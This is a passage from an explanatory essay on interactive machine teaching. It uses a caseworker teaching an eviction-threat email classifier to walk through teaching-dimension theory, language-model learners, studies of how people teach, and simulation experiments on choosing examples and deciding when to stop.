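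None of this helps the caseworker with an error she hasn't seen. She can recognize an error only by comparing the classifier's answer with her own, and she has no answer for an email she hasn't read. If she repairs every error as soon as she finds it, the number of known errors returns to zero each time, whether she has given 70 labels or 700, and whether the classifier misses 800 households or none.

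### Adding features only after an error

*Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (Meek, Simard and Zhu, 2016) compares how much work a teacher must do under two procedures for supplying features and labels. In open featuring, she can add a feature at any time. In error-driven featuring, she can add one only when the classifier gets a training example wrong. The paper counts the labels needed by an ideal teacher, who always labels correctly and knows the learner, the target concept and every text in the pool.

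Under open featuring, a linear learner with enough features to express the concept needs at most one more label than it has features. With a single feature, the teacher needs to label only two emails, the highest-scoring one that is not a threat and the lowest-scoring one that is. The learner in the proof puts its cut-off halfway between their scores, so it classifies every other email correctly.

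Error-driven featuring needs at most twice as many labels. Suppose the concept needs all d features. Before the teacher can add the last feature, she has to show that the previous d − 1 are not enough, which takes at most d + 1 labels. Those labels also rule out every smaller set of features she passed through, because a rule that uses fewer features is a rule with some weights set to zero. After adding the last feature, she needs at most d + 1 more labels to teach the concept, so the total is at most 2(d + 1).

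With 30 word lists, that makes 31 labels under open featuring and 62 under error-driven featuring. The Microsoft researchers who taught web-page classifiers gave 400 to 800 labels and still had errors, but the ideal teacher already knows the right answer for every text.

Error-driven featuring protects teachers from their own bad features. This matters most for nearest-neighbour learners, because one irrelevant feature can change which texts count as similar. If the caseworker adds email length as a feature, a short threat may end up closer to a short thank-you note than to a long threat. Meek and colleagues give an example with nine objects, in which a nearest-neighbour learner with one feature needs three labels. Adding a poor second feature raises this to seven, while adding a good one reduces it to two. The number of extra labels caused by one bad feature can grow without limit as the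 pool of texts grows. A linear learner is much safer, because each extra feature raises the bound on labels needed by only one.

The restriction also keeps out good features. The caseworker may know from experience that landlords change locks, but under error-driven featuring she can't add a list for it until a training error allows it. Meek and colleagues say that an ideal teacher would have no reason to accept this rule. The rule might suit a teacher who sometimes picks bad features or who gets ideas from errors, and they recommend testing it with real people.

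Simard and colleagues' claim that a teacher's features are immune to over-training is convincing only for features she thinks of in advance. For a cooking classifier, she would then choose the word "recipe" over "the", even if "the" happened to work better on the training set. A feature she adds to repair a training error has no such protection. This problem affects both their loop and error-driven featuring.

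The teacher could deal with twenty awkward emails by giving each its own list, containing the name of that tenant's landlord. A consistent learner would then fit all twenty, but the lists would not help with most other households. She is unlikely to do this because she understands housing, but the procedure allows it, so preventing over-training here depends on her judgement.

Both of the procedures that Meek and colleagues analyse continue until the classifier labels every text in the pool correctly. If someone could check when that happens, the accuracy claim would be easy to prove for a fixed archive. Each round adds one misclassified email to the training set. Provided the teacher can always supply a feature that the labels require, a consistent learner gets that email right from then on. The archive has 100,000 emails, so no errors can remain after 100,000 rounds. In the worst case,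 however, the teacher has to label the entire archive by hand, and the guarantee does not cover emails that arrive next year.

### How many examples a teacher needs

The guarantee is useful if a good teacher can finish much sooner. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of well-chosen labelled examples that can rule out every concept the learner might return except the correct one. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) calculates it for two simple tasks and compares it with the number of questions active learning needs.

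In one task, a buyer teaches a robot the highest price she will pay for a car. Prices run from $10,000 to $30,000, and her limit is $19,000. Two examples are enough to teach this limit, as with any single cut-off: $19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not. A robot that halves the range with each question needs 14 questions to find her limit among about 20,000 possible prices.

In the other task, prices run from $500 to $1,500, and the buyer accepts anything from $1,260 to $1,360. Four examples are enough: $1,259 is too low, $1,260 and $1,360 are acceptable, and $1,361 is too high. The robot needs 26 questions, and it uses the first 14 to find a single acceptable price. It tries the middle of the range, then the quarter points, the eighths and the sixteenths, until it gets its first yes at about $1,312. By then it knows that $1,250 and $1,375 are unacceptable, so about 60 whole-dollar prices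 remain on each side. It then needs six questions to find each end of the buyer's range.

Suh and colleagues call those first 14 questions blind search. Narrower targets take more questions, up to about 2 divided by the fraction of the range that the target covers. The charity's emails can't be lined up like prices, but the calculation gives an idea of the scale. If the emails about changed locks formed a single stretch of 40 among the 100,000, blind search could take 5,000 questions, or nearly 28 hours at twenty seconds each, and a teacher could avoid all of it by supplying one such email.

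An ideal teacher never needs more examples than active learning, because the labeled examples that active learning uses to identify a concept are also enough to teach it. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest set of examples that is enough. Most teachers are not ideal, so Suh and colleagues consider three kinds. An optimal teacher gives a smallest possible teaching set. A seed teacher is less efficient but includes at least one positive example from every separate region of the category. A naive teacher is anyone else, including someone whose examples don't help at all.

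The table gives the worst case for each. T is the teaching dimension, A is the number of questions active learning needs, and B is the part of A that is used for blind search. In the price-range task, T is 4 and A is 26. Under mixed control, the teacher can choose up to T examples, and then active learning takes over.

| Who chooses the examples | Optimal teacher | Seed teacher | Naive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
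| Teacher only | T | No limit | No limit |
| Learner only | A | A | A |
| Teacher first, then learner | T | T + A − B | T + A |

There is no limit when the teacher has sole control, because she can go on giving correct examples that rule out nothing new. Suppose the buyer with the $19,000 limit truthfully says that $19,000 is acceptable, then $14,500, then $12,250, and so on down. She never mentions a price that is too high, so the robot cannot rule out a limit of $25,000. The caseworker would make the same mistake if she correctly labelled a hundred more emails about bailiffs, because the classifier could still reject every email about changed locks. The "no limit" entries also cover a teacher who stops because she wrongly believes she has finished.

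Mixed control limits how many examples a naive teacher can use. The teacher wastes at most T examples before the learner takes over, and active learning then needs at most A more, so the total is at most T + A, or 30 in the price-range task. Because T is never more than A, the total is at most twice what active learning alone needs. Suh and colleagues tested these bounds with 481 people.

The ceiling depends on the kind of active learning in the proof, which searches systematically until it finds every region that matters. Text-classification tools generally use much weaker methods, such as uncertainty sampling, which may never select the locks email for labeling. Under the theory, the caseworker is a seed teacher only if she supplies an example of every separate kind of threat. If she has never thought of changed locks, she is a naive teacher, however well she knows housing law.

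Text also has far more dimensions than a list of prices. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) gives an earlier result for rules that require several features at once. If r of the n features matter, the teaching dimension is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, teaching the rule "contains both 'landlord' and 'locks'" takes four examples. Two positive examples, an email with just those two words and an email with all 1,000, show that no other word has to be present or absent. Two negative examples, each missing a different required word, show that both are necessary.

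No email the charity has received contains all 1,000 words. A teacher who chooses from an archive can use only the emails in it, so she may need many more than four. Meek and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only examples that exist in the pool, but their ideal teacher then has to know the whole pool.

A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the work by Suh and colleagues, thought the theory added little new and wanted a more realistic task, perhaps one involving language. The reviewer expected more interesting inefficiencies in such a task because teachers would not intuitively grasp the rules available to the learner. Suh and colleagues leave teaching with features to future work.

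### When the teacher has to find the errors herself

Simard and colleagues treat the search for new errors as out of scope, but others have studied what a searcher could guarantee. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) combine ordinary labelling questions with requests for a counterexample, which here means a text that every rule still under consideration gets wrong.

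The algorithm starts with the simplest possible rule, which selects no emails. The caseworker refutes it by finding one threat. The algorithm then allows more complicated rules and shows her emails on which those rules disagree. She labels them and looks for another counterexample. The algorithm stops when she reports that there is none and the remaining rules disagree on only a small share of the archive.

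Requests for counterexamples can save a great deal of labelling. If the category consists of five separate stretches of a line and the target error rate is one in a thousand, the algorithm makes at most 15 requests for a counterexample, five for the stretches and ten for the error rate. The number of labels it asks for grows only slowly as the target error rate falls. Without these requests, active learning may need a number of labels proportional to 1 divided by the error rate.

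The proof divides the classifier's possible errors into two groups. Some are on texts where the remaining rules disagree, and the labelling questions keep these below the target. The others are on texts where all the remaining rules agree. The algorithm asks no labelling questions about those texts, so the proof can count these errors as zero only because the searcher has correctly reported that no counterexample exists.

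The locks email may well be in that second group. If every rule still under consideration relies on the caseworker's existing word lists, they all reject it. She might search for a counterexample for an hour and honestly but wrongly report that there are none. The algorithm would then stop, and the guarantee would not hold. In practice, people are much more reliable at recognizing an error they have found than at judging that none are left.

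Interactive machine teaching is meant to spare the teacher from having to know how the learner works, but the optimal teachers in these proofs all know this. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows that a teacher without this knowledge may need far more labels. Suppose the right answer is to select nothing, and the learner is considering only that rule and one that selects a particular email. One label is enough if the teacher knows which email it is. Otherwise, she may have to label every email in the pool, since any she leaves out could be the one.

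The teacher can do better if she can see the learner's predictions as she teaches. Dasgupta and colleagues give a method that needs few teaching examples even though the teacher doesn't know the learner's rules. In one simulation with 4,000 points, a learner trained on 19 examples came within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached when trained on all 4,000. However, the method compares the learner's predictions with the right answers for the entire pool. In the two-rule example, the teacher still has to label or check every email to be certain.

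This case is contrived, since real learners seldom single out one email in 100,000. But a classifier could plausibly misclassify only the 40 emails about changed locks, and the same reasoning applies. Until she labels or checks one of the 40, she has no evidence from those emails that anything is wrong.

### When the learner is a language model

Replacing the word lists with a prompted language model makes some of the conditions easier to meet. The feature language becomes more expressive, because the caseworker can describe almost any distinction in words. The archive and her chance of labeling an email correctly stay the same.

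The model is not a consistent learner, though. She can put the locks email in the prompt as an example of a threat, and the model may still not classify it as one. Adding a feature enlarges the set of rules available to a linear learner, but lengthening a definition is not guaranteed to do the same for this model. She also cannot rely on Meek's diagnosis, because she has no way to establish that no available rule fits her labels.

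*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) studies learners that make mistakes when they check whether a rule fits an example. Most teaching theory assumes that learners never make these mistakes. If a learner discards each rule as soon as an example contradicts it, one faulty check can permanently eliminate the right rule.

In one experiment, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was asked with its reasoning set to the minimum whether 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 each divide every number from 1 to 1,000. Each question was repeated 20 times, and the share of wrong answers was the error rate for that check. For numbers that exactly one of the five divides, the model was then asked 100 times which one it was. When a number had low error rates on the checks, the model named the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time, and often never. A teacher who ignored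 the error rates could pick a number on which the model was wrong more than half the time, or even every time.

Telle and colleagues chose a weak model because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on this task. The experiment shows that a teacher can reduce errors by choosing examples the learner handles reliably, but not how often a current model would misapply a definition of eviction, which is much vaguer than divisibility.

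They also distinguish between teaching a learner to identify a concept and teaching it to use the concept. A model might identify the caseworker's definition perfectly and still apply it wrongly to some emails. Its accuracy is 1 minus its average error rate in applying the definition. Suppose that rate is 1% for both threats and harmless emails. The model finds 1,980 of the 2,000 threats, but it also selects 980 of the 98,000 harmless emails, so its precision is only 67%. Better examples would not help, because the model has already identified her definition.

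Telle and colleagues instead propose a guarantee that teaching will probably produce an approximately correct classifier. For instance, there might be a 95% chance that the model agrees with the teacher on at least 99% of texts. To calculate such a figure, the teacher needs to know how often the learner makes mistakes on particular rules and texts. The researchers could measure this for division because a computer can calculate the right answers, but the charity would need someone to read the emails to determine the correct labels.

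Training a pre-trained model on the caseworker's labels, instead of prompting it, may make it possible again to fit them all, although models that fit the same labels can behave differently on other texts. If she adds the locks email to a prompt as an example and the model then classifies it correctly, she may have fixed the problem, or the model may have been right by chance. She could run it another 20 times to find out, but that would test only that one email.

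## What studies of people teaching show about the abilities it needs

The proofs assume a teacher who labels every email correctly, supplies any feature the learner lacks and has one fixed concept in mind. Real teachers do only some of this. Ramos and colleagues set out interactive machine teaching in 2020 and argued that it should use people's intrinsic teaching abilities. They built a teaching tool partly to observe how people without machine-learning expertise would teach.

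The loop needs at least four abilities. Judgment is choosing a label without being able to state the rule. Insight is seeing why two texts differ and naming the difference. Foresight is guessing which features and cases will matter in texts the person hasn't seen yet. Sensemaking is forming the category while exploring the texts. The caseworker might use all four within minutes of opening the email about the locks. She can tell it is a threat, sees how it differs from an email about lost keys, guesses other landlords cut off the heating, and starts to wonder what she means by "eviction".

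### Teaching a person who plays the machine

Some of the most detailed observations come from role-play in the 2019 study with office materials. Ramos and colleagues had 20 people each spend 45 minutes teaching a pretend system to label documents as "business", "food" or both. Researchers played the system and said what it did or did not understand. The teachers used sticky notes to write down whatever they thought it should know, and arranged the notes into a summary. When the researchers said the system did not know what a "header" was, teachers explained it through font size or the order of the content.

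*A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models* (Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar role-play with pictures. The researchers recruited 12 people at a large technology company, half of whom had never built a machine-learning model. The learner was an imaginary system called Pixie, and the concept was a person playing tennis, a person riding a bicycle or a bird's nest in use. Eight people then taught the bicycle concept to a working prototype. As with emails, these teachers had to explain a category that was new to the learner, though pictures are easier to take in.

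Besides labels, people in both role-plays gave features, relations between concepts, and rules such as labelling a document "food" if certain keywords appear more than five times. Some marked evidence as strong or weak, or gave it a star rating. Others gave procedures, such as reading the title first.

Ramos and colleagues told the people teaching the system not to worry about how it worked, but these teachers formed theories about it anyway. Many assumed that a useful feature must belong to only one label, so some rejected "money", which could apply to both food and business. Ramos and colleagues wrote on a poster about the work that teachers withheld useful knowledge because of how they thought the learner worked.

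The caseworker could make the same mistake by leaving out "landlord" because it appears in complaints about damp as well as in threats. Suppose a logistic regression learner has one feature for "landlord" and one for "locks", each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and z = −3 + 2 × landlord + 2 × locks. An email with only one of the words has z = −1 and a probability of 0.27. An email with both has z = 1 and a probability of 0.73, so the classifier selects it. Without the "landlord" feature, the email about changed locks and the one about the canal holiday would get the same probability.

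Teachers judged the learner by more than its answers. Eight of Pixie's 12 role-play teachers tried to adjust their explanations to what they thought the learner knew. They wanted to know its vocabulary, what it could see in a picture and whether it was learning at all. *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* (2022) uses "machine state" to mean the information a tool gives about the learner. It recommends showing teachers enough of this information to understand the learner's current limits before they correct its mistakes.

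The prototype showed that a teacher can misread that state. Sultanum and colleagues told people that the system would take everything they taught into account, but its predictions depended only on the boxes people drew and labelled on the pictures, not on their written descriptions. One teacher felt during training that the system "was thinking about the concept in the way I was". When its answers on a set of harder pictures seemed "completely off base", the teacher partly blamed muddled descriptions. In both cases, the teacher credited the descriptions with an influence they did not have. This is only one person's experience, but it is a good reason not to assume that teachers who feel in control of a system actually are.

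Small studies like these can show that something happens, but they are poor evidence of how often. For instance, seven of the eight people who used the prototype said they had ignored or forgotten its panel on learning progress for most of the session. Even if those eight were a random sample of teachers, the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. If one teacher in ten has a habit, about 12% of random groups of 20 teachers would include nobody who has it. The role-plays also involved no trained classifier, so they cannot show whether the knowledge people offered would have improved one. The researcher playing the learner could understand explanations, such as what a header is, that a classifier might not be able to use.

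### Judgment

The caseworker's labels are valuable partly because she can give them without explaining them. One teacher who used the Pixie prototype counted a scooter with a seat as a bicycle, but not the same scooter without the seat, and said, "Don't ask me to explain that one. I can't". Similarly, the caseworker may be sure that "he says we should start looking around" is a threat from one landlord and friendly advice from another, without being able to say why.

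A yes-or-no label records the expert's verdict but not how sure she was. Three of the eight prototype users wanted to qualify particular examples, for instance by giving a tandem less weight because it is not a typical bicycle. With plain labels, the landlord's hint counts as much in training as a letter from the bailiffs. If she marks the hint "undecided" instead, the example adds nothing to training.

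People's judgments also vary from one day to the next. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, had people label the same texts more than once and found that they gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, the caseworker would change 17 or 18 of her 70 labels on a second attempt. Her rate could be much lower, since a thank-you note is hard to mistake for a threat, but it could easily be higher among the emails she finds difficult.

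In a systematic review, Abercrombie and colleagues found that researchers rarely report this kind of consistency. These researchers usually report how well different people agree, which doesn't help a charity with one caseworker. The caseworker could check her own consistency by relabelling 50 old emails with the first labels hidden, which would take about 17 minutes. If she changes many of the labels, the learner may be performing poorly because her labels conflict, and another word list won't fix that.

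### Insight

To repair a representation error, the caseworker has to say what distinguishes two emails that the learner treats alike. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, describe a way to get this from an expert. One of the four data scientists they interviewed worked on legal texts and had first tried watching experts label, but the experts' explanations assumed too much background in law. The data scientist then asked them to make the smallest change to a text that would change its label, and to discuss why the label changed.

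The caseworker could start with "My landlord is changing the locks on Friday" and add "and will drop off my new keys". The added words mean the message no longer describes a threat, because the tenant can still get in. Once the caseworker notices that access makes the difference, she can name the sub-concept and look for other examples.

Park and colleagues built a tool in which experts justify labels in five ways, including altering the text and picking out important words. They tried it on restaurant reviews with 12 people in a laboratory and 88 online. People who picked out words rated themselves as more successful but found the task more stressful. We cannot tell from these ratings which method gives the best features.

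An experiment in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) measured this more directly. People looked for features by comparing examples individually or in sets, and saw either the raw data or visual summaries. The summaries led to features that produced better classifiers, but comparing sets helped only when combined with summaries. Reading a set of threats next to a set of harmless emails may therefore not help much unless the tool also shows what each set has in common.

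Some differences are hard to put into words. Pixie's teachers struggled to explain the difference between "natural" and "man-made", or what water looks like, and showed pictures instead. Ng, Suh and Ramos, in *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching*, call identifying and expressing useful knowledge "knowledge decomposition". They studied how people do it when teaching a learner to classify texts, because earlier work had concentrated on what teachers provide and included little about how they come up with it.

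An explanation can also fit the examples a teacher has seen but fail on later ones. One prototype user described riding a bicycle partly as a person holding the handlebars. That works for pictures of riders, but someone pushing a bicycle also holds the handlebars, which the user had not thought of when writing the description. The caseworker's "news article" list failed in the same way.

### Foresight

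Sultanum and colleagues gave the teachers in Pixie's role-play five to ten minutes to describe their concept before they saw any pictures of it. The teachers began with the typical case and then moved on to exceptions. One teacher, describing a tennis player, started with the racket and the ball, then mentioned the height of the net and the sweatband on the player's wrist.

The teachers soon found gaps in their descriptions when they saw the pictures. One had to change an explanation to include an unusual-looking bird's nest. Another began to qualify more statements with "usually" after seeing counterexamples. The prototype allowed similar qualifications, such as saying that a helmet appears "sometimes". Estimating how many riders wear helmets is much harder than saying that they do, and only two of the prototype's eight users applied these qualifications consistently.

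Sultanum and colleagues recommend an exercise like this to get teachers started, but warn that it may reinforce a teacher's first, imprecise idea of the concept. They had no comparison group that skipped the exercise, so its benefit remains a reasonable guess.

Foresight matters more when the teacher has to write a definition. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) observe in *Revolt* that comprehensive instructions for paid labellers are often too hard to write, even for concepts that seem simple. Workers fill any gaps in the instructions in different ways. Much like a new worker, a language model given the caseworker's one-sentence definition has to guess what she would say about a lodger or a houseboat.

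The five practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed all said they kept running into "unknown unknowns" when colleagues, testers or early users brought up cases that nobody had anticipated. One had spent two months adjusting prompts. Accuracy improved, "but at some point we just had to settle".

A teacher can also see an unusual case and underestimate how common it is. One prototype user questioned whether to label something that would probably appear only once in the training pictures. That doubt is sensible if such cases are just as rare in the rest of the collection. But if an archive holds 40 emails about changed locks and a random sample includes only one, the caseworker could reasonably dismiss it as a one-off, although 39 other households are in the same situation.

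### Sensemaking and concept evolution

Some teachers in the role-play with documents looked through the pile before labelling anything. One said this was "to have a sense of what is there". Ramos and colleagues suspect that people who do this are quickly forming a simple set of rules in their heads. If so, the caseworker's idea of a threat depends partly on which emails she happens to read first.

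Looking at examples can also show teachers that a concept they thought was obvious is unclear. One prototype user said, "I was under the impression that a bicycle is a clear concept", but found out that it wasn't. In the role-play, one of the tennis teachers could no longer continue with the same reasoning without contradicting every earlier explanation.

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) gave the name "concept evolution" to changes in a person's idea of the category they are labelling, which can make their labels inconsistent. To find out how common this is, the researchers had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. By Amershi's account, the experts agreed with their own earlier labels an average of 81.7% of the time, which means each changed about 37 labels on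 average.

Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this. Random slips should turn a "yes" into a "no" about as often as the reverse, so 37 slips might split 18 to 19. If 30 labels changed in one direction and only seven in the other, the boundary has probably moved. This kind of imbalance was statistically significant for six of the nine experts, but the test doesn't show why their boundaries moved. After four weeks, some may have refined their idea of the category, while others may have forgotten where they had drawn the line.

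Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labelling, which lets people sort examples into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone labelling pages about cats might keep separate groups for cat posters and lions, and could later move, merge or split them. The caseworker could put people staying on a friend's sofa in a group of their own, and use its name to recall what she decided last time. An assisted version of the tool also suggested groups and displayed similar items.

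People preferred structured labelling to ordinary yes-or-no labelling, and with it they revised significantly more labels and labelled more consistently. Consistent labels can still be wrong, as when a caseworker always puts lodgers in the wrong group. But revising does seem to help. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010), in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, found that people naturally went back and revised while teaching, and that this improved their models of difficult concepts.

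Professionals who define categories also work this way. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) analyses 20 definitions that professional content moderators wrote in their regular work, along with the discussions behind them. The moderators typically started by splitting a concept into simpler parts. They then searched for borderline images, which exposed gaps and ambiguous wording, and revised the definition. Although these definitions were for images and were written by teams, the moderators' process suggests that unsettled concepts are a normal part of the work, even for professionals.

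When a teacher works with a language model, reading its output can also change the standards she uses to evaluate it. Lee and Kahng cite Shankar and colleagues (2024), who call this criteria drift. Sometimes the change is an improvement, as when a surprising answer reminds the caseworker of a kind of tenancy she had forgotten. But she might also read 50 answers that treat lodgers as harmless and gradually come to agree. Her agreement with the model would then rise although the model had not changed and the lodgers were no safer.

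### When the target concept moves

Suppose on Monday the caseworker labels an email "no threat" because the sender is only being asked to leave a friend's sofa. By Friday she has read a dozen similar emails and decided that these people need a call too. Her Monday label now contradicts her target concept, so it is a mislabelling error in Meek's scheme, although it was correct by her standard when she gave it.

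Whether she finds out depends on how expressive the learner is. If her word lists don't distinguish the Monday email from a Friday one, the conflict shows up as a training error. A more expressive learner, with a separate feature for every word, may be able to fit both, for example by treating "sofa" as harmless and "spare room" as a sign of danger. There is then no training error to alert her to her change of mind, and the learner will go on rejecting people who sleep on sofas.

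With a prompted language model, she can rewrite the definition without worrying about old training labels, but small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) reports how three language models labelled the same texts under different definitions. One text described about a dozen people protesting outside a high school. All three models correctly included it under a definition that required at least three participants and excluded it under one that required 50.

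The models were less reliable when one definition was strictly narrower than another. Any text that fits a definition of assassination covering only successful attacks should also fit the broader definition. Yet 4.5% to 9.6% of the texts that a model included under the narrow definition were excluded under the broad one. So when the caseworker adds a clause to exclude something, she should also check for emails that the model newly includes.

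The labels she keeps for testing still need updating. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes a way to avoid relabelling everything. After a definition changes, a program finds the items that the change could affect. It relabels those whose new label follows exactly from the new definition, and a person labels some or all of the ambiguous ones. If the charity hands over its mortgage repossession cases, the program can relabel the emails she tagged as mortgage repossessions, but she has to label one that says only "they are taking the house" herself.

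When the concept changes, the same classifier can have a different test score that is also correct. The classifier in the first example found 1,200 of 2,000 threats, a recall of 60%. Suppose the archive also contains 300 emails from people whose friends or relatives want them to leave, and the classifier selects none of them. These emails are harmless by the caseworker's Monday standard, so recall is still 60%. By her Friday standard they are threats, which raises the total to 2,300 and lowers recall to 52%.

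When the nine experts labeled a set of emails twice, they agreed with themselves on 81.7% of the emails on average. A classifier that reproduced each expert's first labels exactly would therefore match only 81.7% of the second labels on average. Where an expert's two labels differ, any yes-or-no answer matches one and contradicts the other, so the best possible average agreement with both sets is about 90.9% (81.7% plus half of the remaining 18.3%). Someone has to decide which set counts before the classifier can be checked against what the teacher intended.

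Some errors count as errors under either standard. The man whose landlord is changing the locks was facing eviction by both Monday's standard and Friday's, so a classifier that misses his email is wrong. Only the cases on which the caseworker could change her mind, such as the sofas, are uncertain. For those she can write down her current definition, date it and relabel the test emails to match. The charity can then check how well the classifier follows that definition. If she later changes her mind about lodgers, she will have to relabel the affected emails again.

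## Experiments on choosing examples and knowing when to stop

To test whether one way of choosing emails is better than another, researchers need a collection in which every text already has the correct label. They can then replace the teacher with a program that looks up the labels, repeat the same session a hundred times, and measure exactly how well the classifier performs at each point.

### Teachers who never make mistakes

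In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated a teacher who labelled 200 Amazon customer reviews from a pool of 10,000, ten at a time. After each batch, they retrained a logistic regression classifier on features from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. They measured the classifier's true F1 score on another 10,000 reviews, which the teacher never labelled.

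The researchers tried four categories. Book reviews made up a quarter of the pool, and film and television reviews made up about 6%, the closest of the four to the charity's 2%. The table gives F1 scores averaged over 100 runs.

| How the teacher got the 200 reviews | Books | Films and television |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Keyword search to start, then random sampling | 0.84 | 0.34 |
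| Uncertainty sampling | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Keyword search to start, then uncertainty sampling | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All 10,000 reviews labelled | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The searches used phrases suggested by five data scientists, such as "IMDB" and "Oscar", and ended once the teacher had labelled two reviews in the category. Even though the data scientists knew the reviews, their phrases "cinema" and "Rotten tomatoes" found none about films or television. When the teacher kept searching whenever fewer than a quarter of the labels were positive, random sampling reached about 0.60 on films and television. The extra searches made almost no difference with uncertainty sampling.

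Uncertainty sampling did much better in these experiments than Simard and colleagues' dismissal of it as trivial would suggest. The learner probably explains much of the disagreement. RoBERTa's features already cover most of what a review might say, so a few labels near the decision boundary are very informative. If the learner had only the caseworker's word lists as features, uncertainty sampling would still fail to select the email about changed locks.

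Levonian and colleagues also used cross-validation on the labelled reviews to compute the performance estimate that a tool might show the teacher. After 200 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling, the estimate was more than 0.1 below the true F1 score on three of the four categories and too high on the fourth, films and television. The low estimates arose because the labelled reviews were the ones the model found hardest, so they made a harder test than the collection as a whole. In a typical run on books, the estimate fell as the classifier improved. A teacher who saw it fall might well give up on a classifier that was nearly as good as it could get.

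One remedy is to draw two of every ten reviews at random and compute the estimate from those alone. Levonian and colleagues found that this reduced the bias but made the estimate less stable. Of 200 labels, 40 would be random, and only two or three of those would be about films or television. In the charity's archive, 40 random emails would contain less than one threat on average, too few to estimate recall.

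Titung and Alm (2022) set out to compare teaching with active learning directly in *Teaching Interactively to Learn Emotions in Natural Language*. Their learner sorted Reddit comments into 14 emotions, with about 2,800 comments for training and 700 for testing. In the active-learning runs, the learner selected comments it was unsure of, and it performed as well as a learner trained on all the data after using about half of it. In the teaching runs, a simulated teacher chose the comments, but it also used a form of uncertainty sampling, called margin sampling, which picks texts whose two most likely categories are almost tied.

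The teaching results were similar to those of active learning with margin sampling. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a person who understands emotions would choose better comments than the learner, but it does compare rules for when to give a label. The learner stopped improving earlier when the teacher labeled only its wrong guesses than when the teacher gave a label whenever the emotion changed from one comment to the next. A caseworker who labels only mistakes may therefore improve the classifier less than one who also confirms correct guesses.

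The simulated teacher took its labels for the Amazon reviews from product records, so it had no borderline cases to judge. It labelled every review it received, was not subject to fatigue and never rephrased an unsuccessful search. The simulation also did not test the decision to stop, because the program ended every session at 200 labels.

### People who know the answer and still stop early

Suh and colleagues let 481 crowd workers make that decision in an experiment. Each worker taught a robot which car prices were acceptable, either up to a cut-off or within a range, as in the theory the experiment tested. The workers knew the exact prices and whether the robot was set up to learn a cut-off or a range. Two well-chosen examples were enough for the cut-off and four for the range.

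Some people chose all the examples and decided when to stop, while others only answered the robot's questions. In the mixed condition, people could give the first two or four examples, and then the robot asked questions until only one answer was possible. The table covers people who had no training in how to teach.

| | Cut-off | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Person in charge: stopped too early | 15 of 38 (39.5%) | 22 of 37 (59.5%) |
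| Person in charge: gave a smallest possible set | 12 of 38 (31.6%) | 12 of 37 (32.4%) |
| Robot in charge: examples needed | 14 | 26 |
| Mixed: average examples needed | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Mixed: gave a smallest possible set | 19 of 38 (50.0%) | 12 of 31 (38.7%) |

A buyer with a $19,000 limit stops too early if she tells the robot only that $19,000 is acceptable and $20,000 is not. That sounds clear to a person, but it leaves the robot with 1,000 possible limits, from $19,000 to $19,999. Other people gave more examples than the robot needed. Of the 20 who began with a pair of examples that identified the cut-off exactly and were free to continue, eight added at least one more.

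The task may have encouraged early stopping, because the instructions asked for the fewest examples that would make the price clear and crowd workers have a reason to finish quickly. But the researchers had excluded 59 people who gave a wrong label, so those who remained were the more careful workers. A caseworker seems unlikely to be better at judging when she has fully taught "threat of eviction" than these workers were at judging when they had taught a single number.

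The mixed condition worked because the robot could detect when teaching was complete. The answer had to be a cut-off or a range, so the robot could list the possibilities that remained. No text classifier has such a list for what the caseworker means by a threat. She can still supply the first examples herself and then answer questions, as in the mixed condition, but she can't use the robot's method to decide when to stop.

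People also made more labeling mistakes when the computer chose the examples. They gave the wrong label 4% of the time when the robot chose the price and 2.2% of the time when they entered it themselves. Suh and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention to the robot's examples. In the range task, people gave 17.3 labels a minute when answering questions and 2.8 when thinking up examples, but both versions took about a minute overall.

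An error rate of 4% matters more when the category is rare. Suppose the caseworker labels 1,000 random emails, of which 20 are threats, and mislabels 4% of the threats and 4% of the harmless emails. She would correctly label about 19 threats, but she would also label about 39 harmless emails as threats.

Some people misunderstood the learner. One added a price from the middle of the range because a typical example seemed helpful, though it did not help the robot. Suh and colleagues tried showing people optimal examples for other prices and, for the range task, also tried a step-by-step explanation with quizzes. Both increased the share of people who taught optimally, and the explanation worked better. Some people who had seen only the examples said they had just copied the pattern.

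Software may not be able to write such lessons yet. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested machine-generated explanations of how to choose informative examples, using problems about electric circuits, water flow and ordered lists. The explanations did not improve people's choices. Perhaps the hand-written lesson did better because it was about one simple learner that people could picture as a number line, which is harder to do with the caseworker's learner.

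### Searching with a map

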